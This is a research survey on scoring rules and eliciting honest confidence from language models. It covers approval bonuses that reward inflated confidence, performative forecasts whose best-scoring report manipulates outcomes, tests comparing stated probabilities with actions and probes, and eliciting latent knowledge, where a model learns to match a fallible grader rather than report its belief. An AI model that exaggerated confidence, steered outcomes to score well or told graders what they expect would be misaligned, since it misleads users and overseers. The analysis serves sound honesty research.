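*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that if a smooth term h(r) that depends on the report r is added to a smooth, strictly proper score, the score stays strictly proper only if h is constant. At the honest report, r = p, the slope of the original expected score is zero, so the slope of the new one is h′(p). Honesty can be best at every p only if h′ is zero everywhere. The reward for correctness in RLCR doesn't cause this problem, because it doesn't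 depend on the stated confidence.

The trilemma has three requirements: an agent must always choose the most useful action, state that action's exact probability of success, and get approval to act. Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can meet all three if, for some tasks, the most useful action's true probability of success is below the approval threshold. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an agent that honestly reported that probability would not get approval. The result depends on requiring the exact probability for each task. Suppose half the tasks have a success probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.95. An agent that always stated the average, 0.725, would be calibrated in the ordinary sense and would clear a threshold of 0.7 every time, but its stated confidence would be useless for deciding which tasks to check.

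A supervisor who anticipates exaggerated reports can still avoid bad approvals. To approve only tasks with a probability of at least 0.7, the supervisor can raise the threshold by the square root of the bonus. If the bonus is 0.04, the threshold becomes 0.9. Agents with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 then claim 0.9 and get approval, while those below 0.7 would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain from the bonus. If the bonus is 0.16, the method fails because the threshold would have to be 1.1, and a probability can't exceed 1. The method also requires the bonus to be the same for every task.

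To test the theory, Lovén and colleagues sampled 32 answers from Qwen2.5-7B for each of 100 tasks and selected the one with the highest combined score. With a threshold of 0.7, on tasks where the model's true success rate was below 0.7, 66 per cent of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19 per cent without selection. Averaged over all tasks, a large approval bonus raised the squared error of the confidences by 41 per cent compared with selection without a bonus. Two other small models gave similar results. But the researchers selected the answers using a formula that included the correct answers, so it isn't surprising that the selected answers had the properties it rewarded. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, because the model almost always stated a confidence of 1 when asked. Whether a model would learn the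 same exaggeration in training remains untested.

One proposed remedy is to have a separate model state the confidence, without rewarding that model for getting approval. The separate model would need to know as much about the task as the agent does.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The usual theory also assumes that a forecast has no effect on what it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956 and that most later work kept it. The assumption fails when people act on a forecast, which is then called performative.

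Suppose a model forecasts whether the workshop's supplier will run out of a part, and customers who read the forecast order early to be safe. If the model reports a probability r, the true probability of a shortage becomes 0.2 + 0.5r. The only self-consistent report, which is still accurate after customers react, is 0.4. But a report of 0 has the lowest expected Brier loss. If f is the true probability after customers react, the expected loss is f(1 − f) + (r − f)², which here simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1r.

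| Announced probability r | Resulting probability f | Unavoidable loss, f(1 − f) | Loss from inaccuracy, (r − f)² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The best report is 0, even though the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a shortage after that report. Announcing 0 calms customers and makes the outcome easier to predict, which more than makes up for the inaccuracy. With log loss, a report of 0 would risk an infinite penalty, but the best report is still only about 0.18, and the true probability of a shortage after that report is 0.29.

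Details of the score that normally don't matter can now reverse the incentive. The Brier reward is −r² + 2rc − c², where c is 1 if there is a shortage and 0 otherwise. The last term doesn't contain r, so dropping it ordinarily leaves the best report unchanged. Here, dropping it makes the expected reward 0.4r, so the best report becomes 1, the report that causes the most shortages.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for every strictly proper score, there are situations in which only one report is self-consistent but another scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, a self-consistent report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never the best one. The error is limited if the forecast has little influence. For example, if the probability of a shortage were 0.32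 + 0.2r, the self-consistent report would still be 0.4, but the best report would be 0.37.

For yes-or-no questions, some scores bring the best-scoring report as close as desired to an accurate one, provided the outcome's response to the forecast has a known limit. These scores must penalize the same small misreport vastly more at some probabilities than at others, which would make them hard to use in training. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper scores can reward manipulation in yes-or-no forecasts, and proposed a simple class of scores that discourages it in a model with audits.

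Some situations have several self-consistent reports. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether there will be a run on a bank, with customers rushing to withdraw their money. Because readers react to the forecast, probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each prove accurate if announced. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, so the score does not favour the one that makes a run less likely. Under their formula for how readers react, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is that a run is certain. Announcing it makes a run about 95 per cent likely, which gives an expected loss of 0.054.

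### Scoring reports without their effects

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a different kind of training avoids this incentive. The training algorithm treats the outcomes of earlier announcements as fixed and fits the next report to them, rather than choosing the announcement that scores best after its effects. If the model first announces 0, shortages occur 20 per cent of the time, so it next announces 0.2. The rate rises to 30 per cent, then 35 per cent, and the reports approach 0.4. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes works roughly this way. Reinforcement learning could push the model towards announcing 0 if each announcement affected its own outcome and training strengthened the announcements that scored best.

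Another remedy is to hide the report whenever it is scored. A random device erases, say, one forecast in a hundred before anyone reads it, and only the erased forecasts earn a reward. The model doesn't know in advance which forecasts will be erased. The report affects the reward only when nobody reads it, so the model has no incentive to influence readers. If the probability of a shortage is 0.3 when there is no forecast, the best report is 0.3.

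This makes the model forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which is a slightly different question. Once customers read the forecast of 0.3, the probability of a shortage rises to 0.35. The method also requires that erased reports never leak and that the erasure itself doesn't affect the outcome. It removes only the report's influence, so a model that could also place orders with the supplier would still get a better Brier score by making a shortage either certain or impossible.

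## Testing whether reports match what models act on

The calculations so far start from a known belief and work out which report scores best. With a real model, an observer sees the report and has to find the belief some other way. Suppose a model answers "1 day" and the repair takes ten. The answer alone doesn't show why the model gave it. The model may have been nearly sure, wrongly, that the repair would take one day. It may have had the lopsided belief from the repair example and reported the mode because training graded its answers as right or wrong. Or it may have expected the repair to take ten days and said one anyway.

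### What could count as a belief

Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets or paying them according to a proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. Training rewards do change what a model reports, but the reward then partly determines the report, so the report can't serve as an independent check.

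There are two main accounts of what to look for instead. In the first, a belief is a state inside the network that marks a claim as true, false or probable and affects what the network writes. In the second, a belief is a disposition to act. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from a version of the second account in which a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by attributing that belief to it and assuming it is rational.

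An internal state can carry information without being a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that a belief is defective if it is false, but that some other representations can be false without being defective. A model that predicts web pages about the misprinted manual needs to represent the time the manual gives, and this representation helps it predict those pages even though the time is wrong.

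Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like, and a state can meet each one to varying degrees. Much of their evidence comes from probes, which are small, separate models trained to read some property from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

| Standard | What the internal state should do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | be mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | one set of probes fell from over 80 per cent accuracy to 40–60 per cent on sentences with "not" |
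| Coherence | fit together across negations, rewordings and combinations of claims | other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", can also be coherent |
| Uniformity | work in the same way across subjects | the pattern that marks truth seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities |
| Use | affect the output as a belief would | nobody knows the overall procedure by which a model chooses its words |

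No single standard is enough. For example, if the manual is right about nearly all other repairs, an internal marker for "the manual states this" would do almost as well on a test of accuracy as a marker for truth.

A model may also have no single belief to find. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, takes this view in The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*. He compares a model to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another, where it makes no sense to ask which food the book prefers. Anthropic found that its model Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and a separate, unconnected one to judge whether the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find it plausible that models do have degrees of confidence, but warn that the usual experiments may fail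 to measure them.

The mechanisms behind a model's reports and its decisions could give matching answers even if they are unconnected, since both learned from the same text. Experiments can measure how closely the reports match the decisions.

### What an action adds to a stated probability

Suppose a model reports that each of 200 repairs has a 20 per cent chance of taking ten days, but it advises renting a replacement machine for only half of them. In that half, 30 per cent of the repairs take ten days, compared with 10 per cent in the other half. The reported probability is perfectly calibrated, because 20 per cent of all the repairs take ten days. But the advice separated riskier repairs from safer ones, so it used information that the reported probability left out.

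Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turn this idea into a test. If a stated probability p is the belief behind a decision, then among cases with the same p, the action a should not help to predict the outcome θ:

$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

The reason is that the expected value of an action depends on the case only through the probabilities of the outcomes:

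$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,u(a,\theta)$$

Here u(a, θ) is how much the decision maker values action a when the outcome is θ. If two cases have the same p, each action has the same expected value in both, so any difference in what the model does must be chance. The test assumes that u doesn't depend on other details of the case, because otherwise any behaviour would fit some choice of u. We can run the test without knowing u, and the model need not always pick the best action.

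A model that stated random numbers and acted at random would pass this test. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require the model's choices to shift consistently, as p rises, towards actions that are worth more if the condition is present. They prove that a model's behaviour meets both requirements exactly when it matches that of some roughly rational decision maker who believes the stated probabilities.

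They tested this on four medical tasks, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. The model gave a probability of illness in one conversation. In a separate one, it diagnosed the patient as ill or not ill, or deferred the decision. The table shows how much the squared error in predicting the true diagnosis fell when the predictions used the model's action as well as its stated probability.

| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Childhood fever | Diabetes |
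|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% |

A more sensitive statistical test found that the action carried extra information in all 16 combinations, so no model's stated probability was a complete summary. But outside heart disease, the loss was modest for every model except Llama. In nine combinations, choices clearly shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly failed to do so only for Llama on fever.

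The researchers also asked the models for probabilities and told them in the prompt that their answers would be graded by squared error, a proper score. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's replies changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question, but Llama's changed substantially more.

A model can fail the test without hiding anything. For example, it might round 0.18 and 0.22 to 0.20 before reporting them but act on the unrounded numbers. A model can also pass with inaccurate reports. Under the reward for approval in the previous section, the best report is the model's probability plus 0.1. That distortion would pass, at least for probabilities below 0.9, because each report still corresponds to one belief. To an observer, the model would look like one with honest reports and different preferences. The approval bonus at 0.7 is easier to detect because it leads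 models with beliefs of 0.35 and 0.60 to make the same report. If their actions still followed their beliefs, the actions would provide information that the reports don't.

### Inferring a belief from many replies

Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases, rather than treating any single reply as the belief. The cases came from three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three questions were about how likely something was, and the other 13 required decisions, many of which were the same problem in different words. For example, a model should act at a probability of one third or more if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. The same threshold applies to accepting a bet that gains two points if won and loses one if lost.

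The researchers assumed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 replies to a case. The stated probability equals z on average, and the chance P<sub>j</sub> of saying yes to decision j rises with it:

$$\log\frac{P_j}{1-P_j}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0$$

After fitting α and β for each question, they estimated z in new cases from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference, which counts against the view that a model's replies to different questions are unrelated, at least for questions like these.

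They then estimated z from the stated probability alone. For the best models, this kept over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance achieved with the other 15 replies. For example, if the other 15 replies ordered 90 per cent of pairs correctly and the stated probability ordered 87 per cent correctly, the share kept would be (87 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 92.5 per cent. The share was much lower for weak models, whose replies also followed a common pattern less closely.

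This share measures how well a report orders the cases, so it wouldn't fall if a model exaggerated every probability by the same rule. The estimated z wouldn't reveal the exaggeration either, because its scale comes from the stated probabilities. Exaggeration could show up in the model's decisions. A model that adds 10 percentage points to its reports, and follows an instruction to act at a probability of 20 per cent, would appear to act only at 30 per cent. But a model that reports accurately and cautiously waits for 30 per cent would look the same. In the experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models often demanded a higher probability before accepting a bet than before making an equivalent decision that was worded differently.

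A coherent belief can also be false. A model would score very well if it relied on the misprinted manual in all 16 replies, or if it kept up the same pretence throughout. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

The belief may also be a property of the conversation more than of the model. In another experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about each case five times, and the researchers drew five probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation between estimates for the same case came from differences in the reasoning before them. This may explain part of what actions added in the medical tests, where the probability and the decision came from separate conversations.

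### Inferring the loss from the decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, infer the loss that a model acts as if it were minimising from its stated probabilities and decisions. They test the same models on the same four medical tasks.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for a diagnosis of illness, 4p for a diagnosis of no illness and 0.5 for deferring. The best decision is therefore "not ill" when p is below 0.125, "ill" when p is above 0.5, and deferral in between. An observer who sees where a model switches between decisions can recover the ratios of the three losses. The researchers allowed for some randomness, so a decision with a lower expected loss was more likely but not certain.

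The models also had to state their costs, once for the task in general and once for a particular patient. The table shows how often a model's decision was best given its stated probability and each set of costs.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Costs fitted to the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
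| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions, but the gap is still large for every model except Llama. Neither kind of cost explains Llama's decisions well. The models generally overstated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm, relative to how they acted, and couldn't reliably describe the loss behind their decisions.

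The models also could not reliably adopt costs specified in a prompt. The fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning. Giving the models the true probability of illness also made them act as if deferring cost more, although the prompt contained nothing about costs.

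The method assumes that a model states the probability it believes. A model that can't defer and diagnoses illness whenever its belief is above 0.2 acts as if a missed illness were four times as bad as a false alarm. If it reports probabilities 0.1 higher than it believes, it appears to switch at 0.3, and the inferred ratio falls to 2.3. Yamin and colleagues found that random noise in the probabilities hardly affected their estimates, but consistent exaggeration would still bias them because it doesn't average out as noise tends to.

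### Comparing probes with stated answers

A probe doesn't rely on the model's words, so it might detect a misreport. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast of a news event would turn out right. The table compares the probes with the models' stated confidence. The middle columns show how often a right forecast got a higher value than a wrong one.

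| Model | Right above wrong, stated | Right above wrong, probe | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 76% | 76% | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 67% | 77% | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 69% | 78% | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For the Eternis model, which its developer had trained to forecast, the stated confidence distinguished right forecasts from wrong ones as well as the probe did, but it was too high. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 came true 70 per cent of the time. The probe learned the correct scale from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, so its better calibration doesn't show that the model had a calibrated belief and misreported it. Relabelling the stated numbers might work as well as the probe. In a test on mathematics with a model trained to state calibrated confidence, relabelled stated confidence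 had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

The same study gives stronger evidence that a model's written reasoning can be incomplete. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the Eternis model's prompt. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than 0.05, but in 107 of them the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5 per cent of those 107 cases.

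Sometimes the information missing from a model's answers is already in its output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time because it gave "YES" a probability above one half for every conclusion. That probability still ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for a probe. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, and putting four worked examples in the prompt did about the same. The bias towards "YES" was present before preference training, so a reward for agreeable answers didn't create it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities was less than one percentage point.

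Probes can also succeed for reasons unrelated to belief. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found that on most tests of factual recall, a classifier given only the words of the question matched the probe. Such a probe may be detecting that a question belongs to a difficult type. Stated confidence was no more reliable, since slightly different prompts produced numbers that barely correlated. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found only a weak average link between stated confidence and output probabilities across 30 models.

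Changing the activations gives better evidence than reading them. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found one pattern of activations that tracked how often a model answered a question correctly and another, almost unrelated, that tracked its stated confidence. Strengthening a confidence pattern in Llama-3.1-8B raised its average stated confidence on mathematics questions from 45 to 86 per cent, and reversing it lowered the average to 18 per cent. The experiment shows that this pattern affects what the model says, but not that the model uses the accuracy pattern for anything, which Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use would require. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) similarly notes that a probe can read a model's internal state correctly and still fail to predict its behaviour.

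### Telling the explanations apart

Asking for other summaries and decisions can separate some of the explanations for a wrong answer of "1 day". Suppose the observer also asks for a time by which the job is 90 per cent likely to be finished. The model then chooses between renting a replacement machine by the day and paying a flat fee equal to two days' rent. The fee is cheaper on average under the lopsided belief, which has a mean of 3.5 days. Finally, a probe estimates the probability that the workshop has to order a part. These are the results one would expect if the model aims to keep the average cost low:

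| Why the model said "1 day" | 90 per cent time | Rental choice | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was nearly sure of one day | 1 day | by the day | low |
| It gave the mode of the lopsided belief | 10 days | flat fee | about 0.2 |
| It expected ten days and concealed this | probably 1 day | flat fee, unless it conceals this too | high |

A model that concealed its belief in every reply and every decision would behave the same as one that was simply wrong. Only the probe could distinguish the two, and only if earlier tests had shown that the probe responds to whether a part is needed rather than to some feature of the question.

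A mismatch between a model's words and actions doesn't prove concealment either. A model trained with enough right-or-wrong grading might answer any question about time with its single best guess, including the question about 90 per cent. If it still paid the flat fee, its replies and rental choice would match the last row of the table, even though it had only carried over a habit from training.

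## When the best-scoring report is an honest one

A model that answers "1 day" because right-or-wrong grading trained it to answer that way isn't hiding anything, but a customer who takes the answer as a firm forecast will still be wrong about what the model believes. Whether the answer is honest depends partly on what the customer meant to ask, and "How many days will the repair take?" doesn't make that clear.

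### Four readings of a plain question

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues list four ways to read such a question when the answerer thinks several answers are possible. The table applies each reading to the repair and adds a score that would reward the resulting reply.

| What the question might mean | Reply for the repair | Score that rewards it |
|---|---|---|
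| Is there a duration that you believe is right? | "No", if belief takes a probability above 0.35 | right-or-wrong, with enough of a penalty for errors |
| How probable is each duration? | 0.35, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20 | a strictly proper scoring rule |
| What duration do you expect on average? | 3.5 days | squared error |
| What is your best guess? | 1 day | right-or-wrong |

Friedl and colleagues adopt the best-guess reading and note that the other readings would need different definitions of honesty. They call an answer honest if the speaker thinks no other answer is more probable, and truthful if it is true. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, his occasional wrong calls are honest but not truthful. The same is true of a referee's call when he overrules a correct report because he wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes.

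By this definition, "1 day" is an honest answer for the repair, although the model gives it a 65 per cent chance of being false. "3.5 days" isn't honest, because the model is sure that the repair won't take exactly that long. But if someone wants the average for a budget, "3.5 days" is accurate and "1 day" would be wrong.

The definition ignores how confident the speaker is. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday could name any date and count as honest. "I don't know" wouldn't count, because it isn't a possible value of the birthday, though many people would consider it the most honest reply.

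### What makes a good guess

Philosophers have studied when it is reasonable to name an answer that is probably wrong. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, use the example of a student choosing between four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38 per cent went to Yale, 30 per cent to Harvard, 20 per cent to Stanford and 12 per cent to NYU. "Yale" is a good guess, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange guess, even though it is more probable than "Yale or Harvard" (70 per cent against 68). It seems that a guess shouldn't include one school while leaving out a more probable one.

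Dorst and Mandelkern explain this as a trade-off between being right and being specific. In their model, a false guess is worth nothing and a true one is worth J<sup>s</sup>, where s is the share of the possible answers that the guess rules out. The number J is at least 1 and measures how much the guesser values a specific answer. A guess with probability p then has an expected value of

$$p\,J^{\,s}$$

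"1 day" rules out three of the four possible repair times, so its expected value is 0.35 × J<sup>3/4</sup>. The table compares it with less specific guesses.

| Guess | Probability | J = 2 | J = 3 | J = 4 | J = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.99 | **2.80** |
| 1 or 3 days | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.04 | **1.20** | 2.40 |
| 1, 2 or 3 days | 0.80 | 0.95 | **1.05** | 1.13 | 1.60 |
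| 1, 2, 3 or 10 days | 1.00 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"1 day" becomes the best guess only when J is above about 8.6. A speaker who cares less about being specific could hold the same belief and reasonably say "1 or 3 days". Grading a single answer as right or wrong removes this choice, and so does a definition of honesty that allows only one value. A weakness of the model is that it treats durations as unordered, like law schools. Most people would find "1 or 3 days" odd and say "1 to 3 days" instead.

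*Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes a test of the theory. People saw a box of 12 balls in four colours and guessed the colour of a random draw, naming as many colours as they liked. With three balls of each colour, almost everyone named all four. With nine balls of one colour and one of each of the others, most people named only the common colour. The theory fitted the results well overall. But when the four colours had five, three, three and one balls, it predicted that most people would name two colours, and they mostly named one or three.

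Quillien and two colleagues have a rival theory that predicts this result, in which a guess conveys a rough probability distribution. "Red or blue" then suggests that blue is more likely than yellow, which would be wrong for a box with equal numbers of blue and yellow balls. If listeners also interpret guesses this way, "1 day" might suggest that one day is much more likely than the alternatives, when the model gives it a probability of 0.35 and gives three days 0.25. This remains a conjecture, because the experiment tested how people make guesses, not how they interpret them.

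A good guess also depends on the wording of the question. If a user asks how many days the repair will take, the model's most probable answer is "1 day". If the user asks whether the repair will take one day, its most probable answer is "no", with a probability of 0.65. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that choosing the most likely answer conflicts in this way with the requirement that a person's guesses fit together. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that a guess can be good for one question and bad for another. A user who received both replies might suspect the model of lying, but both are honest under Friedl and colleagues' definition, and right-or-wrong grading rewards both.

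### How much confidence an assertion claims

Chatbots often don't mark their guesses as guesses. "The repair will take one day" is an assertion, and philosophers disagree about how much confidence an assertion requires. A common view is that people should assert only what they know. If so, a model that gives one day a probability of 0.35 misrepresents itself by writing that sentence, even though one day is its best guess. Philosophers support this view by pointing out that "How do you know?" is usually a natural reply to an assertion, and that "It will take one day, but I don't know that it will" sounds wrong.

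In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue for a much lower standard. Suppose Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. If someone asks who will win, "It'll be Claire" seems a good answer, although it has only a 25 per cent chance of being true. They think that speakers should assert what they believe about the question under discussion, and that a belief can be as weak as a best guess.

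Mandelkern and Dorst also discuss a game-show contestant who admits to not knowing when the Seven Years' War began. When the host insists on an answer, the contestant says, "The war started in 1760." That seems fine, but "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did" still sounds wrong. A rule against asserting what one doesn't know can't explain the difference, because the contestant doesn't know in either case. Mandelkern and Dorst tentatively suggest that speakers must act as if they were certain while making an assertion, whatever they believe. Philosophers who favour the stricter view reply that the contestant would do better to say "My guess is 1760".

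If Mandelkern and Dorst are right about acting certain, listeners can't judge a speaker's confidence from the assertion alone. They need other clues. The game-show audience has just heard the contestant admit ignorance, and everyone in the office knows how lotteries work. A chatbot user often has no such clues, because the model may state a country's capital and a 35 per cent guess in the same tone. So a flat "one day" could mislead the user even if assertion is as weak as Mandelkern and Dorst claim. They accept that the standard varies with the situation, and that a witness under oath shouldn't just say whatever seems most likely. "My best guess is one day, but it could take ten" would be acceptable whether or not they are right about assertion.

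It seems mostly right that any summary is honest as long as the listener knows which one it is. "Most likely one day" and "3.5 days on average" both accurately describe the model's belief, and nobody who reads the labels would confuse them. But a speaker can still choose a summary in order to mislead. A workshop that wanted the job could tell a customer "most likely one day", knowing that the customer had a deadline in a week and would go elsewhere if told about the one-in-five chance of ten days.

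### Naming the summary wanted

Forecasters dealt with the ambiguity by making the request more precise. Gneiting advised naming the summary or disclosing the score in advance, much as a benchmark prompt with an open rubric does. He bases the first option on a 1985 work by Murphy and Daan, who assumed that forecasters receive a "directive", such as to forecast the expected value. The evaluator should then choose a measure that rewards following it.

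If a client tells a forecaster that the score will be error as a share of the actual price, the client can understand why Gneiting's Mr. Bayes forecasts a price of almost zero, but someone who later sees only the number would be badly misled. People who never saw the score can still understand a forecast labelled "mean" or "median", so naming the summary seems better than disclosing the score for answers that users may pass on.

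Gneiting also argues that when a forecasting competition uses several scores with different targets, participants should be free to submit a separate forecast for each score. A user could similarly ask a chatbot for a job's most likely duration, its average duration, and a time by which it is 90 per cent likely to be finished. Gneiting regards a full probability distribution as the ideal forecast, but says that practical needs often require single numbers.

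Even when a question is precise, the best-scoring report in training is honest only if the scoring rule rewards the summary requested. Suppose a prompt asks for the average but the grader uses absolute error. Training then pushes the model to report its median, 2 days, as the average. A developer could train on questions that request different summaries and score each with the matching rule. If every question used the same rule, the model might learn to ignore the wording.

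Friedl and colleagues write in an appendix that no such score exists for the mode, the summary their definition of honesty requires. They cite Heinrich's theorem, but it concerns continuous quantities, and their framework uses discrete variables. For a finite list of answers, right-or-wrong grading elicits the mode whenever a single answer is most probable. They rely on this in the same appendix when they describe a referee who is rewarded for every correct call, as checked by an infallible video review, and conclude that he does best by making the call he thinks most probable.

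### When the grader can be wrong

The main difficulty is that right-or-wrong grading needs a grader who knows the right answer. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced the general problem of training a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check. Researchers call this eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the people asking.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells the main ELK example, in which an AI system guards a diamond. The developers reward the system when a camera shows the diamond in place, so they would also reward it if a thief taped a photograph of the diamond over the lens. They could train a second part of the system to answer "Is the diamond safe?", but the people grading its answers would see the same photograph. This part might learn to report what the system knows, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the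 camera would believe and report that instead.

Friedl and colleagues first show that if a model is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so rewarding truth also rewards honesty. The information condition is demanding because what the model observes must leave only one possible answer. A fact the model could work out meets this condition, but the length of a repair that might take anywhere from one day to ten does not.

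They then add a grader that forms its own best judgement E from what it can see. The model earns 1 if its answer matches that judgement and 0 otherwise. Write x for what the model observes and Y for the true answer. The honest answer and the best-scoring answer are then

$$y_{\text{honest}}=\arg\max_y P(Y=y\mid x),\qquad y_{\text{score}}=\arg\max_y P(E=y\mid x)$$

The grader makes "learnable mistakes" if its answer differs from the model's own for some question in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that every fully capable model then gives the grader's answer instead of its own. This follows because a fully capable model is defined as one that earns the highest expected reward, and matching the grader earns that reward.

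The misprinted manual, which gives one day for a three-day repair, is a case of this kind. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure that the repair takes three days but expects 70 per cent of raters to trust the manual. Its expected reward is 0.7 for answering "1 day" and at most 0.3 for answering "3 days". Asking the model for probabilities wouldn't help, because a proper scoring rule would then reward it for predicting the raters' labels.

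Random errors do less harm. If a rater recorded the right duration 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picked one of the other three at random, the most probable rating would still match the most probable duration, so the honest best guess would still score highest.

### Perfect feedback in training

Correcting every mistake in the training data wouldn't guarantee honesty either. Suppose raters check answers against the manuals, and every manual in the training data is right. One model learns to answer from its knowledge of the machines, and another learns to predict the manual's answer. Both get full marks. If a machine with a misprinted manual arrives after training, the first model answers "3 days" and the second answers "1 day", as the manual does.

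Friedl and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and that the training method is indifferent between all models that are fully capable on the training data. Under these assumptions, training may produce a model that simulates the grader. The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the grader. Both goals lead to the same answers throughout training but different ones elsewhere, so a model that aims to match the grader can get full reward in training and still be dishonest later.

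A forecasting contest rewards forecasters for each forecast that needs to be honest, but a chatbot gets no reward for most of the answers it gives after training. Training therefore has to produce honesty that continues without a reward. A well-chosen score can make honesty the best policy on the questions it grades, but it can't by itself determine how the model will answer the rest.

### Assumptions and replies

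The theorems describe idealised models. A fully capable model gives the best-scoring answer under every change in circumstances that the theorem covers, which no real system does. The theorem about learnable mistakes also assumes that an answer affects nothing except the reward, so it doesn't apply to forecasts that customers act on. Both theorems assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If a model had concepts that people lack, it might be unclear what would count as an honest answer to some questions.

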